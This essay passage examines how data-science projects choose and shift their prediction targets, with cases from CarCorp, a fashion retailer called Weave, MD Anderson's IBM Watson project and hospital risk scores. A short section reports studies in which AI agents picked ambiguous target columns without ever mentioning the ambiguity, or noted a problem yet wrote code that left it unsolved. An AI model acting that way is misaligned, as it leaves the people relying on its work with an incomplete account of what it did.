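The CarCorp case is good evidence that a goal can change several times for reasons that each seem sensible. Passi was present for some of these changes, and the notes on the 500 threshold date from June, when Alex was working on it. The evidence on the original goal is weaker because it comes from Brian and Ron's descriptions in November. Passi and Barocas chose this project because its problem formulation was particularly prominent, so it cannot show how often such changes occur. They say they saw similar dynamics in several other projects.

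The ethical argument relies on predictions about a system that CarCorp never used. People scoring below 500 would not necessarily have lost access to loans, because CarCorp might have sold their details at a lower price instead of discarding them. The case also can't show that a poor objective damaged the business, because the project ended when Alex could not predict the proxy, before anyone learned whether predicting it would have kept dealers.

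The case also doesn't fit the usual complaints that managers explain too little or that data scientists care only about accuracy. The business analysts proposed the 500 threshold themselves. Elsewhere in the project, the data scientist noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month, suspected errors, and wanted to fix the data. Two senior managers corrected this assumption, explaining that people with good salaries can still have debts or a past bankruptcy.

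### Similar compromises elsewhere

Passi and Jackson describe another project by the same team, which predicted customer churn for a subsidiary they call "DeltaTribe". Its chief technology officer wanted the model to catch every departing customer first and reduce unnecessary calls only later. The data scientists instead tuned their models to avoid flagging customers who were likely to stay.

The officer gave an example in which staff contact 2,700 customers a month, 500 of whom are about to leave, so about 19% of the calls reach a departing customer. The team's better model was right about roughly 30% of the customers it flagged, which badly disappointed a business analyst who had expected 80% or 90%. But that figure doesn't measure how many of the departing customers the model finds. If a list with 30% precision included all 500, staff could reach them with about 1,700 calls, but if it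 included only 100, it would fail the officer's main requirement. The analysts still agreed to a pilot after finding that the factors the models relied on matched their own experience.

Guerdan and colleagues interviewed data scientists in education and healthcare about past projects and a hypothetical one, and found similar compromises. The interviewees judged possible target variables by their validity, predictive performance, simplicity, resource requirements, and whether the definition would work at other sites. When a target fell short, they used five tactics.

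| Tactic | What the data scientist does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reuses a target from similar work | Predict whether applicants will earn a college grade average above 3.0, as other admissions teams had |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes | Measure "work ethic" by comparing students' grades with the grades their test scores predict |
| Swapping | Replaces the outcome | Predict kidney problems instead of heart problems in diabetes |
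| Bridging | Uses a cheap outcome and checks it against a better, scarcer one | Estimate reading ability from an early online lesson, then check it against the available test scores |
| Refining | Adjusts the definition | Revise the rules for identifying a pet's disease 20 to 30 times with a veterinarian |

Guerdan and colleagues classify CarCorp's change of target as swapping. CarCorp gave up some validity, as the people Guerdan and colleagues interviewed often did, but it still could not predict the new target.

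Bridging might have exposed a weak proxy earlier. CarCorp had approval decisions from a few dealers, so it could have checked how often those dealers financed people above and below 500. The dealers might not have been typical, but the check would have required no new model.

One interviewee abandoned a project after finding a flaw hidden by the model's good accuracy. The model was supposed to identify which of a clinic's patients were at risk of celiac disease, but it was trained only on patients who had been tested, who already looked sick to their doctors. CarCorp faced a similar risk because its approximate scores came from only some of its suppliers.

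Guerdan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and interviewed nobody about finance. Their study shows that data scientists in other fields make similar compromises, but not how common these are. They suggest that teams set a minimum for each criterion before starting a project, so that standards don't slip as it proceeds.

### Comparing several targets before choosing

CarCorp's staff considered one definition after another. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested what happens when people can compare many at once. They asked 48 students in science and technical fields to choose a target for identifying students whose grades or mental health had suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants could use any one of ten survey answers or combine two with "or",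 giving 55 candidates. The software quickly trained a model for each candidate they examined and showed the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it found.

Each participant did two tasks, using two of four versions of the software. One version gave no recommendations, one ranked candidates by sensitivity, and one ranked them by relevance to the goal. The fourth put candidates first if no other candidate was better on both sensitivity and relevance. The software estimated relevance by comparing the candidate's wording with the goal's.

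Participants who saw no relevance scores chose targets with higher sensitivity but with relevance more than one standard deviation lower. Without recommendations, they typically began with relevant targets and drifted toward ones that were easier to predict. Participants in all four groups rated their final choices as moderately relevant, so those who drifted did not seem to notice.

The estimated relevance is a proxy, and people who can see a score may try to raise it. Guo and colleagues partly addressed this by recalculating relevance from participants' own judgments, and they found the same pattern. Sensitivity alone is also a poor guide because it ignores false alarms, so a target that applies to nearly everyone can score well if the model flags nearly everyone. The researchers also selected survey answers that forced a trade-off between the two measures. Experts might be harder to sway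 than students.

Showing relevance beside performance could still have helped CarCorp's staff see what they were giving up. But it could not have made the matching approach workable, because the software needs recorded outcomes for every candidate and CarCorp had too few approvals.

### Leaving the choice to an AI agent

Companies can now ask an AI agent to do Alex's job, including choosing the target. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, gave five agents 51 tasks in which either of two columns of data could have been the one to predict. The agents chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of tasks and never mentioned the ambiguity. That silence is more worrying than the error rates, which are what one would expect from guessing, since the researchers made the columns hard to tell apart. An agent that always chose the column labeled "1" would have been wrong 39% of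 the time.

Letting an agent ask one question before it started recovered much of the lost performance. But agents encouraged to ask also did so when the task was clear, and agents told to ask sparingly failed to ask when it was unclear. The test also supplied a truthful answer to every relevant question, whereas CarCorp's staff might not have had an answer because they were still working out what a good lead was.

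An agent can also choose the right column to predict but train the model on the wrong cases. For *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction software for child welfare, healthcare and employment. A child welfare office, for example, needs to know a child's risk if the office does not intervene. Its records include children whose risk fell because it did intervene, so a model trained on all of them can mistake children who need help for safe ones. One remedy is to train only on cases without intervention, provided the recorded facts account for how the office chose where to intervene. CarCorp's matching model would have faced a related problem, because a dealer's approvals cover only the leads the dealer received.

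Without guidance, the five newest models handled this correctly in 23% of child welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. In 57% of the child welfare responses, they mentioned the problem but wrote code that did not solve it. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the method, 99% to 100% of responses were correct. A simple description of how decisions affect outcomes was nearly always enough for the newest models.

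Somebody who knows the business has to provide that description, and a later review may not make up for its absence. Zhang and Coston cite a randomized study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been instructed to favor.

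## Defining store productivity: two projects at a fashion retailer

The people who could explain a business to its AI developers usually work in other departments, where the developers have no authority. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, a September 2024 working paper by Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, compares two attempts to obtain such knowledge at "Weave", a pseudonym for a multinational fashion company based in New York. The same developers ran both projects, which produced a forecasting tool that the company adopted widely and a scheduling tool that store managers ignored.

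Weave's AI team grew from ten developers to more than fifty between October 2019 and December 2023. It reported directly to the chief operating officer, so it didn't have to compete with other divisions for money, but it had no authority over their staff. Its briefs usually named a broad problem or a metric to improve, so the developers had to work out what to build by interviewing and watching the people who did the work, a process software engineers call elicitation. One of the researchers joined the team's meetings, read its internal messages and interviewed staff without the developers present. The research on the two projects included about 500 hours of observation and 31 interviews.

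### Ten allocators and a sales forecast

Weave sent about 5,000 products a week to some 180 stores in North America. Some stores received more than they could sell, while others ran out. In May 2020, the developers began work on a tool to reduce both problems.

The head of supply chain told the developers that employees called allocators decide how much of each product goes to each store. Weave had ten allocators, all reporting to one manager, who told them to offer the developers interview times.

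The allocators' software recommended dividing stock among stores in proportion to forecast sales. A store forecast to make 20% of an item's sales, for example, would get 20% of the stock. Allocators often overrode the recommendations because they distrusted the forecasts and also considered upcoming events and marketing campaigns. They gave similar descriptions of their work and shared the same complaint about the forecasts, so the developers decided to improve the forecasts.

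They replaced the forecasting method, a weighted average of past sales, with a neural network and left the allocators' screens unchanged. The allocators and their manager approved the plan. A small group tried the new forecasts in summer 2021, and the developers' results indicated that allocation decisions had improved. All the allocators had the tool by early 2022. Narayanan and colleagues give no figures for the improvement.

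Even this objective was a proxy. Weave wanted to match stock to demand, but sales records miss customers who ask for an item after it has sold out. If a store receives ten bags and sells them all by Tuesday, its records show ten sales even if 25 people wanted one. A model trained on these records may keep allocating too few bags to that store. An allocator who knows the store can correct the mistake if they still have time to check.

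### Three views of a good schedule

For the scheduling project, executives asked the developers to optimize "retail productivity", a ratio between payroll and sales. The working paper defines it both as payroll divided by sales and as the inverse, while Stanford HAI uses sales divided by payroll. Weave's store managers had targets such as 4.4% and 5%, which make sense only as payroll divided by sales, so a lower figure counted as better.

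The developers began with the finance managers, who monitored the ratio and worked in the same office. These managers had noticed that stores with similar sales had different payroll costs, and suspected that some store managers lacked the skill to schedule efficiently. The developers adopted this as their working theory.

The finance team already had a spreadsheet, called the Census model, for limiting payroll. A store manager entered the week's sales forecast and saw how many hours the store could schedule without exceeding its target for payroll as a percentage of sales. For example, with forecast sales of $100,000, a target of 5% and average pay of $20 an hour, the limit would be 250 hours.

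Several store managers told the developers that the spreadsheet underestimated the staff they needed. Many had agreed with their district managers to bypass it. One entered a random number and adjusted it until the result came to 5%. Another had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week when the spreadsheet allowed 1,814. Finance could see that managers filled in the spreadsheet, but could learn little from this about how they made their schedules.

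Each group had its own idea of what a schedule should achieve.

| Group | A good schedule | What the group wanted or did |
|---|---|---|
| Finance managers | Keeps payroll low relative to sales | Identify stores with too many or too few staff and adjust their budgets |
| District managers | Has enough staff present when customers arrive, and few idle | Forecast the number of visitors to each store |
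| Store managers | Keeps experienced full-time staff motivated | Give these employees 40 hours a week, although their contracts allowed as few as 30 |

These views led to conflicting decisions. In a slow week, finance would have welcomed cutting the hours of experienced staff. One store manager refused because it would cause tension, and cut the hours of employees on lesser contracts instead. A district manager would have wanted to know which hours were quiet before cutting anyone's.

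The stores also differed in ways the ratio didn't show. The smallest had as few as two people working at a time, which left little to optimize, while the largest had more than seventy on their rosters. Some stores sold to "porters", traders who bought discounted goods in bulk to resell in other states and needed little help from staff. A store with many porters could have an excellent ratio even if its manager scheduled staff badly.

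### Why the developers chose a ratio they doubted

No single manager could introduce the developers to the people who wrote the schedules, because Weave's store managers reported to 36 district managers, who reported to various area and regional managers. The developers sorted the stores into nine groups by their productivity figures and picked one store from each, so the disputed productivity ratio also affected which stores they sampled. They eventually reached five of the nine store managers. When they visited a store in Los Angeles, they waited nearly half an hour and met only an assistant manager, because the store manager was busy with a window display.

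After almost a year of elicitation, the developers still had not settled on one of several options, and one complained that "we don't know which wave to ride". They doubted that a traffic forecast would help, because most store managers reused a standard schedule and would probably ignore it. They rejected the store managers' approach because they expected neither finance nor the district managers to accept it. They thought the finance team's ratio reversed cause and effect, since the number of staff affects sales.

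Under pressure to deliver something, the developers chose the ratio. The finance team had given them the most advice, and satisfying that team seemed the easiest way to finish. But the developers had already seen store managers disregard the Census model, so their objection to the traffic forecast applied equally to the ratio.

The new tool classified stores by their past ratios so that finance managers could adjust each store's target to limit its payroll. The developers tried it in 20 stores and found no effect on revenue or costs compared with a control group. Scheduling did not noticeably change either, because store managers largely ignored the tool. In November 2023, executives canceled the project and began looking for a scheduling product to buy.

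The trial is good evidence that the tool failed to change behavior. It can't show what would have happened if managers had followed the tool, so it did not test the ratio as an objective. A purchased product might be easier to use, but someone at Weave would still have to decide what it should optimize.

### How a better ratio can reduce profit

Suppose a store keeps 60% of its revenue after paying for the goods, and adding staff increases sales, but by less each time. The figures below are invented.

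| Weekly payroll | Sales | Payroll ÷ sales | Gross margin (60%) | Left after payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $88,000 | 9.1% | $52,800 | $44,800 |
| $10,000 | $100,000 | 10.0% | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| $12,000 | $107,000 | 11.2% | $64,200 | $52,200 |
| $14,000 | $110,000 | 12.7% | $66,000 | $52,000 |

Of the four options, the one with the best ratio is the least profitable. Cutting payroll from $10,000 to $8,000 improves the ratio but lowers the store's weekly profit by $5,200. Raising payroll to $12,000 worsens the ratio but adds $2,200 in profit.

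The reason is that an extra dollar of payroll can raise profit without improving the ratio. If *S* is sales, *P* is payroll and *m* is the gross margin rate, profit before other costs is *mS* − *P*. An extra dollar of payroll therefore raises profit if it brings in more than 1/*m* dollars of sales, or $1.67 here. To improve the ratio, it must bring in more than *S*/*P*, the store's current sales per dollar of payroll, which is $10 when the ratio is 10%. If the next dollar would bring in between $1.67 and $10, a manager who follows the ratio will turn down profitable hours. At a ratio of 5%, the upper figure rises to $20.

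The Census model could add to the problem because it treated the sales forecast as fixed. If a store cuts staff and loses sales, its next forecast may be lower, which would lower its next limit on hours. The three retail researchers interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton describe a similar downward spiral, in which temporary staff cuts become permanent or recur.

In *Setting Retail Staffing Levels*, Fisher, Gallino and Netessine (2021) tested an alternative in real stores. They estimated how staffing affects revenue at each store of a large retailer. Managers schedule more people when they expect more customers, so simply comparing revenue at different staffing levels would be misleading. The researchers therefore used chance differences between planned and actual staffing, such as when an employee fails to turn up. They checked their estimates by changing staffing in a few stores, then applied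 the method in 168 stores for six months. Revenue rose by 4.5%, and annual profit rose by nearly $7.4 million after the cost of the added labor.

The effect varied greatly among stores, and in some, extra staff reduced profit. Weave's finance managers may therefore have been right about certain stores, but they could not tell which ones from the ratio. Fisher, Gallino and Netessine also found that stores with experienced managers were among those that could benefit from relatively more labor. At Weave, experienced managers had more freedom to negotiate extra hours, so some of the scheduling that finance considered poor may have been a sensible use of staff.

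Some research also supports the district managers' view. Chuang, Oliva and Perdikaki, in *Traffic-Based Labor Planning in Retail Stores* (2015), studied 46 stores of a women's fashion chain and point out that past sales exclude people who left because nobody was free to help them. In their simulations, staffing based on past traffic earned more than the chain's actual schedules. The timing of shifts also matters. *Estimating the Impact of Understaffing on Lost Sales and Profitability* (2015) reports that all 41 stores studied at another chain had too few staff during a three-hour daily peak. A store could fix this without changing its weekly payroll by moving people from quiet hours to busy ones.

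Estimating the profit from an additional hour would have given Weave's finance and district managers something to agree on. It would have helped less with the store managers' concern, because an experienced salesperson who loses hours may not quit until months after a trial ends. Narayanan and colleagues do not report whether giving experienced salespeople full hours improved sales or reduced departures.

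### Three conditions for learning from experts

Narayanan and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to three features of the work:

- **Clear jurisdiction.** Allocators alone decided how to allocate products, and one manager could give the developers access to all of them. Finance managers, district managers and store managers all claimed a say in scheduling.
- **A central task.** Allocation filled most of an allocator's week. Scheduling came eighth on a list of eleven duties of a store manager, in order of priority.
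- **Uniform practice.** Allocators worked in similar ways, so a few interviews revealed most of what the developers needed. Store managers' methods varied with the size of the store, its customers and their own experience.

The same team worked on both projects using similar interview methods, and the successful project came first, so inexperience can't explain the later failure. But the researchers chose these projects because their outcomes differed, and derived the three conditions from the same two cases. All three conditions were favorable in one project and unfavorable in the other, so it is impossible to tell which mattered. A useful third case would be a task that is central to people's jobs but that several departments compete to define.

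The technical problems also differed. The developers could check a sales forecast against recorded sales and improve it without asking anyone to learn a new tool. For scheduling, they needed to know what sales would have been with different staffing, which ordinary records don't show. They also needed about 180 managers to change their behavior. With better access to those managers, the developers might have found a better question but still been unable to answer it.

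Elicitation may also have helped the forecasting tool by winning the allocators' trust. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studied employees at a fashion company who decided how much stock to send to each store. The paper suggests that employees facing uncertainty may more readily accept advice from an algorithm they can't interpret if respected colleagues helped develop and test it. Weave's allocators helped shape their tool, so its adoption is weak evidence of how much the developers learned from them.

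Stanford HAI reports that Karunakaran advises managers to require experts to respond to developers, to appoint go-betweens, and to narrow projects that stall. Weave, for instance, might have started with its 10 or 20 worst-performing stores. A response rule would have saved the developers time, but it wouldn't have settled which department's definition of productivity to use. Picking the worst stores also requires choosing a measure. If Weave had picked them by payroll ratio, it might have selected stores whose extra staff were bringing in money. Other stores might have made the list through bad luck and improved without help.

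Experts also need time to take part. Wiesenfeld, Karunakaran and Kellogg studied a health organization and a legal company for two years and found that experimenting with generative AI added to experts' already demanding workloads (*AI Experiments Need Domain Experts. Here's How to Support Them*). At Weave, a store manager who spent an afternoon with the developers had less time for customers and sales, which were more important parts of the job.

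### What the allocators' help cost them

By December 2023, Weave employed about half as many allocators as before. Executives considered the forecasting tool very successful and seem to have concluded that they needed fewer people to review its recommendations. Narayanan and colleagues mention this in a footnote but don't say whether the allocators lost their jobs, moved to other roles or left by choice.

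One allocator had practically predicted it, telling the developers, "If you had perfect [sales forecasts], you wouldn't need us anymore". The allocator added that the company's forecasts weren't perfect, and the developers then set out to improve them with the allocators' approval.

Earlier research had suggested that experts resist tools that threaten their main work. Narayanan and colleagues offer the allocators as a counterexample, arguing that people may cooperate when they expect a tool to improve the core of their job. However, the allocators cooperated before the cuts, when they expected better software, so their behavior is a poor guide to what experts would do if they expected to lose their jobs.

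Suppose losing the job would cost an allocator $40,000, and helping the developers would raise the chance of losing it from 10% to 50%. Helping would then cost the allocator $16,000 on average, far more than a better forecast is likely to be worth to a salaried employee. *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a theoretical model of this situation by the economists Joshua Gans and Peter Landry, in which an employer needs a worker's help to train the system that will end the worker's job. The model shows why the terms an employer offers can matter, but it does not measure how often workers refuse to help.

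Experts are now more likely to anticipate the risk. Swanback's *Employees Won't Embrace AI While Leaders Keep Them Guessing* cites a September 2026 Pew Research Center report that people in 34 of 37 countries expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Michelle's *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (2026) reports that some workers already withhold knowledge from colleagues because they fear employers will use it to train AI.

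Developers may find it hard to notice when this happens. One allocator, asked when to override a forecast, called it "a feeling you get after doing this for a while". That may well have been true, since much expertise is hard to put into words, but someone protecting their job could say the same. The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) describes how the engineer Frederick Taylor sent managers with stopwatches into American factories in the early 20th century to record what workers knew. Watching allocators is less useful, because a changed number on a screen doesn't show why they changed it.

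Records can replace some of the missing help. The developers could have compared the allocators' overrides with later sales to see when the allocators beat the forecast, and the forecasting project needed little more than that. The scheduling project depended more on store managers' candor, because only they could explain why they entered false numbers in the Census model.

A company that wants honest answers from experts could tell them before the first interview what it plans to do with their jobs if the tool works, and put any promise of other work or severance in writing. At Weave, executives would have had to make that promise, because the developers had no authority over the allocators' jobs or their time.

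## Buying a cancer adviser: the contracts between MD Anderson and IBM

Weave's developers worked for the company, so they could change their plans without renegotiating anything. A buyer that hires an outside firm has to put what the firm must deliver in a contract, and amend it when the plan changes. In 2012, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas System, hired IBM to build the Oncology Expert Advisor, a tool to help doctors choose cancer treatments. The hospital spent about $62 million on the project. According to the university system's auditors, quoted in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, the tool was not in clinical use when IBM ended its support in September 2016.

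The tool ran on Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. At the public launch, the Texas Tribune (2013) reported that the tool interpreted patient information and medical literature to aid physicians. Lynda Chin, who chaired the hospital's genomic medicine department and was married to the hospital's president, Ronald DePinho, led the project. In fall 2016, the auditors reviewed how the hospital had bought the tool, and the university system released their report the following January. An IBM Watson Health executive told BioWorld that the audit "was not an assessment of the technology."

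### Two goals for one tool

The hospital described its goal differently in two sets of papers for the university system's governing board. In the University of Texas System's *Consent Agenda* (2013), the goal was to analyze large amounts of patient data and find out how treatments work for people with different characteristics. In the system's *Health Affairs Committee* papers (2014), the "ultimate goal" was a tool that helps physicians, including those in community practices, treat most cancers.

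These goals call for different products. Discovering something new about treatment requires records from many similar patients, while spreading what MD Anderson's specialists already know requires their time and a tool that other doctors want to use. Chin later told the health news site STAT that the project lacked enough patient data, from enough sources, to advance the standard of care significantly. This lack of data was a serious obstacle to the 2013 goal but a smaller one to the 2014 goal.

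The choice of first disease made the shortage of data worse. Dinsmore writes in *More Trainwreck Thoughts* that the project began with lower-risk myelodysplastic syndrome, a blood disorder of which MD Anderson treats only about 300 cases a year. He argues that the hospital started with Watson and then looked for something to do with it. An IBM representative's account partly supports this. The representative told Texas Medical Center (2014) that IBM and Chin's team began by trying to "explore ways in which Watson could be applied".

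### What the board approved and what the hospital spent

| Date | Commitment | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | IBM's statement of work begins | One group of leukemia patients |
| February 2013 | Cap on IBM's contract rises to $16.4 million, with work to continue through December 2013 | Five more types of leukemia |
| February 2014 | Hospital requests up to $15 million in donated money for an outside firm | Bringing the tool to a few community practices |
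| By September 2016 | Nearly $40 million paid to IBM and $21 million to $23 million to the consulting firm PwC | Lung cancer added at some point |

The board papers complicate the news site CIO's report that the hospital paid IBM and PwC almost entirely without board approval. The board approved the IBM change in February 2013, and Dinsmore writes that it approved the outside phase a year later. The two requests total $31.4 million, about half of what the hospital spent. Unless the board approved further increases later, the hospital spent about $30 million more than the board had approved.

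The 2013 request described the IBM change as expanding the work "beyond $2.5 million", which suggests that the hospital needed board approval above that amount. The threshold was $5 million by October 2016 (University of Texas System, 2023). The IBM and PwC totals were each more than four times that amount. A buyer can stay under a threshold by dividing work into separate agreements, unless it must add the payments together. In the same 2013 agenda, the university's San Antonio campus sought approval for a software contract because the contract's cumulative payments would pass $1 million.

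The hospital hired IBM under a general services agreement, in force since 2004, that the university system had negotiated for all its campuses. Several other services in the 2013 agenda are listed as "competitively procured", but IBM's are not. MacSurfer reported that most of the project's agreements were made without competition. A competition would have given the hospital an occasion to write down what it needed before choosing Watson, but it might not have produced a usable test. When the hospital planned a request for proposals for the outside firm in 2014, the aims it gave the board still contained no numbers.

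### No test for a correct recommendation

The board papers are summaries, so the full contracts may have been more specific. Still, the board was deciding on millions of dollars, and the papers left out most of what it would have needed to judge the result.

| Link | What the board papers contained | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find insights (2013), assist physicians (2014) | What makes a recommendation correct |
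| Success metric | "Value" to the hospital, "feasibility" in community practices | How to calculate value, and what result would count as feasible |
| Comparison | None | Whether the tool had to beat unaided doctors, existing guidelines or a phone call to a specialist |
| Acceptance criterion | The pilot becomes "fully operational" | Who decides this, and by what test |
| Working conditions | Hospital and community practices | Which record system the tool must work with |

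The payment terms depended on one of these undefined words. If the tool went into full operation, the hospital would pay IBM about a third of the value it gained from Watson, with a minimum of $450,000 a month ($5.4 million a year). The hospital could avoid this fee by running the service itself. The one-third share would exceed the minimum only if the tool produced more than about $1.35 million of value a month. If it produced less than $450,000 a month, the hospital would lose money.

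Paying a vendor for value can align it with a business goal only if both sides know what value means. Suppose a doctor follows the tool's advice and replaces a $60,000 treatment with an equally effective one costing $20,000. The patient and insurer together save $40,000, while the hospital may lose $40,000 in revenue. Depending on the definition of value, the hospital might owe IBM a share of the savings or nothing. If value meant hospital revenue, IBM would earn more from a tool that favored expensive treatments.

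### How a change of disease affects the test

Best Practice AI quotes a Forbes report that the project focused on one type of leukemia, then another, then lung cancer. According to the board papers, the project added five types of leukemia to the original group rather than switching from one to another. Each new disease had its own treatments and clinical trials, and its own terms for the tool to find in patients' records.

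A wider scope also weakens any test designed for the original one. Suppose a contract requires 90% correct recommendations on 200 cases of a single disease. A score of 90% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the hospital spreads the same 200 cases over six diseases, each has about 33, and a 90% score on one disease has a margin of about ten points. The tool could do badly on one disease without anyone being sure of it. A change order that adds diseases therefore needs to add test cases and specify whether the tool must pass on every disease or only on average.

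Dinsmore thinks the 2013 expansion shows that messy medical records were not the fatal problem. Dinsmore argues that the team had been working for eighteen months and would not have asked to add more diseases if the records had been unmanageable. But the board received the request less than eight months after IBM's contract began, so the team may not yet have known how hard the records would be to work with. Nothing in the request indicates that the tool had passed a test on its first disease.

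### Payments and deliverables

Databahn's *MD Anderson Cancer Center Spent $62.1 Million on a failed IBM Watson* quotes the auditors' finding that the hospital paid the contractors' invoices in full regardless of what they had delivered. Lynda Chin called this inaccurate in Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. Chin said the contractors met the deliverables and the team reviewed them before paying. The deliverables differed somewhat from what the contract had described 18 months earlier, which Chin considered natural in an innovation project.

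Both accounts could be true, because an auditor checks an invoice against the contract, while a project leader checks the work against what the project needs at the time. If the team learned that a planned feature was useless and asked IBM for a better one, paying for it was sensible. But without a record of the change, an outsider can't distinguish that from paying for work that was never delivered. A short amendment would have been enough if it recorded the old deliverable, its replacement, the reason for the change and who agreed to it. The university system's chancellor, William McRaven, accepted that projects like this could count as research, but wrote that the hospital had to keep better records to support payments when projects change.

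The absence of the outside pilots is harder to explain as a change of plan. PwC's contract included them, according to *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* in Becker's Hospital Review, but they never took place. Chin attributed this to a "lack of engagement or interest" among partner hospitals, and also mentioned to the auditors the time needed for compliance and security reviews. Dinsmore finds these explanations contradictory, since a hospital with no interest would never reach a security review. Both could be true if some hospitals declined at once and others lost interest while waiting.

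The 2014 papers described this phase as a way to establish whether community practices could use the tool, so good evidence that they could not would have been a legitimate result. But PwC also had to write a business plan. After the hospital had paid PwC more than $20 million, DePinho told employees that the project was on hold so that the hospital could develop "a more mature commercialization plan".

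### The record system the hospital was about to replace

When the board considered expanding IBM's work in 2013, its papers already showed that the source of the tool's patient data would change, which became one of the tool's main problems. The agenda entry just before IBM's concerned a contract worth up to $80 million to support ClinicStation, the hospital's electronic record system, which the hospital planned to keep using while it looked for a commercial replacement.

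The hospital replaced its record system during the project. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the tool, trained on the old records, did not work with the new system and that some of its information was out of date. The contract could have required IBM to connect the tool to whatever record system the hospital was using at acceptance, or set a price for reconnecting it. With either clause, the hospital would have seen the cost before it added five diseases.

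The auditors found that the project had bypassed the hospital's IT approval process. Chin replied that it was a research project, and that the chief information officer, the deputy and the chief technology officer attended its weekly meetings and could have objected. If so, the people who knew about the new record system were at those meetings, but each could have assumed that someone else was dealing with the change. A formal review might have helped by requiring one of them to sign a statement that the tool would still work afterward.

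### What 90% agreement measured

IBM called the project a success and said the hospital could probably have put the tool into use. It defended the tool by saying that its recommendations agreed with experts' 90% of the time. That rate suggests the tool was useful, but its meaning depends on details that a contract should have specified, such as which experts judged the cases and whether they had helped train the tool.

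The mix of cases also affects the score. If 80 of 100 patients have a condition with one standard treatment, a tool could get all 80 right and only half of the other 20, and still score 90%. A community doctor would most want a specialist's advice on those 20.

Agreement with MD Anderson's specialists is a reasonable measure for the 2014 goal of spreading their expertise, but the tool's score should be compared with that of community doctors working without it. A tool that agreed with the specialists in 90% of cases would add little if those doctors already agreed in 88%, but it could change many treatments if they agreed in only 60%. Agreement is a poor measure for the 2013 goal, because a tool would score lower whenever it found a better treatment than the specialists' choice.

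Such figures varied widely in studies of Watson for Oncology, a separate product that IBM developed with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A 2026 review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, found 26 studies comparing its recommendations with the decisions of hospital cancer teams. Agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83% and was generally lower for advanced disease, older patients and hospitals with limited access to the recommended treatments. A team that can't obtain a recommended drug will choose another treatment, even if the recommendation is medically sound.

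The scoring rule also affects the measured rate of agreement between Watson for Oncology and doctors. Watson sorts treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, counted a case as agreement if the doctors' choice was either "recommended" or "for consideration". A buyer who counted only "recommended" treatments would get a lower figure from the same cases.

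### Paying for research without promising a result

Chin described the project as an experiment, which is the best argument against judging it by ordinary purchasing standards. In 2012, nobody could have known how well Watson would read leukemia records. A vendor asked to guarantee 90% accuracy would have refused, charged heavily for the risk or chosen easy cases.

But a contract can specify how a result will be judged without fixing the result in advance. The buyer pays the vendor for completing a phase, whatever the outcome, and funds the next phase only if the result reaches an agreed level. Suppose a hospital plans a $60 million project in three phases costing $3 million, $12 million and $45 million. If the first two phases each have a 50% chance of ending the project, the hospital will spend $20.25 million on average (3 + 0.5 × 12 + 0.25 × 45). The vendor gets paid for honest research,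 and the hospital commits the $45 million only after seeing the results of the first two phases.

In 2014, MD Anderson told the board that the leukemia pilot had "proven the feasibility of the tool" and that the first results of live testing were positive. It gave no figures, and live testing had begun only four months earlier. The board could approve the next phase of the project, but it had no earlier target to check the claim against. Donated money may have reduced the pressure to set one. Dinsmore suggests that a donor's $50 million pledge reassured the team that it need not worry about budget approvals.

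### Specification, procurement or technology

The procurement failures explain how the hospital could keep spending so much, but not why the tool went unused. Stricter purchasing would probably have limited the loss but done less for the tool itself, since the board reviewed the project at least once and approved it without a test.

It is still unclear whether the technology was good enough. Chin told STAT that messy records were a major obstacle, which counts against Watson, because its job was to read them. But hospitals in several countries tested Watson for Oncology on their own patients, so Watson's limits did not keep every product based on it in the laboratory. To settle the question for MD Anderson's tool, independent specialists would have to compare its recommendations with doctors' without knowing which were which. The test would use the old record system and patients whose records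 had not been used to develop the tool. A poor score would suggest that the technology was at fault, while a good score followed by failure on the new system would suggest that the problem was the missing requirement about records.

The evidence for a specification error is stronger. The hospital pursued two goals that needed different data, added more diseases without a published test on the first, and expanded the work while already planning to replace the record system. A better specification still might not have produced a useful tool, because community doctors might not have wanted one.

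In 2014, the hospital told the board that it still had to establish whether physicians outside specialist centers would use the tool in everyday practice. It could have investigated this cheaply by offering ten community practices three months of free written advice from its own leukemia specialists, in the format the tool would use. If the doctors ignored the specialists' advice, they would be unlikely to follow a program that imitated it.

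## Objectives that come with a purchased product: two hospital risk scores

MD Anderson could have written its own definition of a correct recommendation into its contract with IBM, but a hospital that buys a finished prediction tool gets a target variable that the vendor already chose for customers in general. The hospital may never compare this objective with its own goal. Two tools widely used in American hospitals had this problem. One selects patients for extra care, and the other warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs.

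### A score for health needs that predicted spending

Many hospitals and insurers run care management programs that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so organizations use commercial software to choose whom to enroll. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital. The tool scored patients using the previous year's insurance claims, which list diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its program. For those above the 55th percentile, it asked the patient's primary care doctor to consider enrollment.

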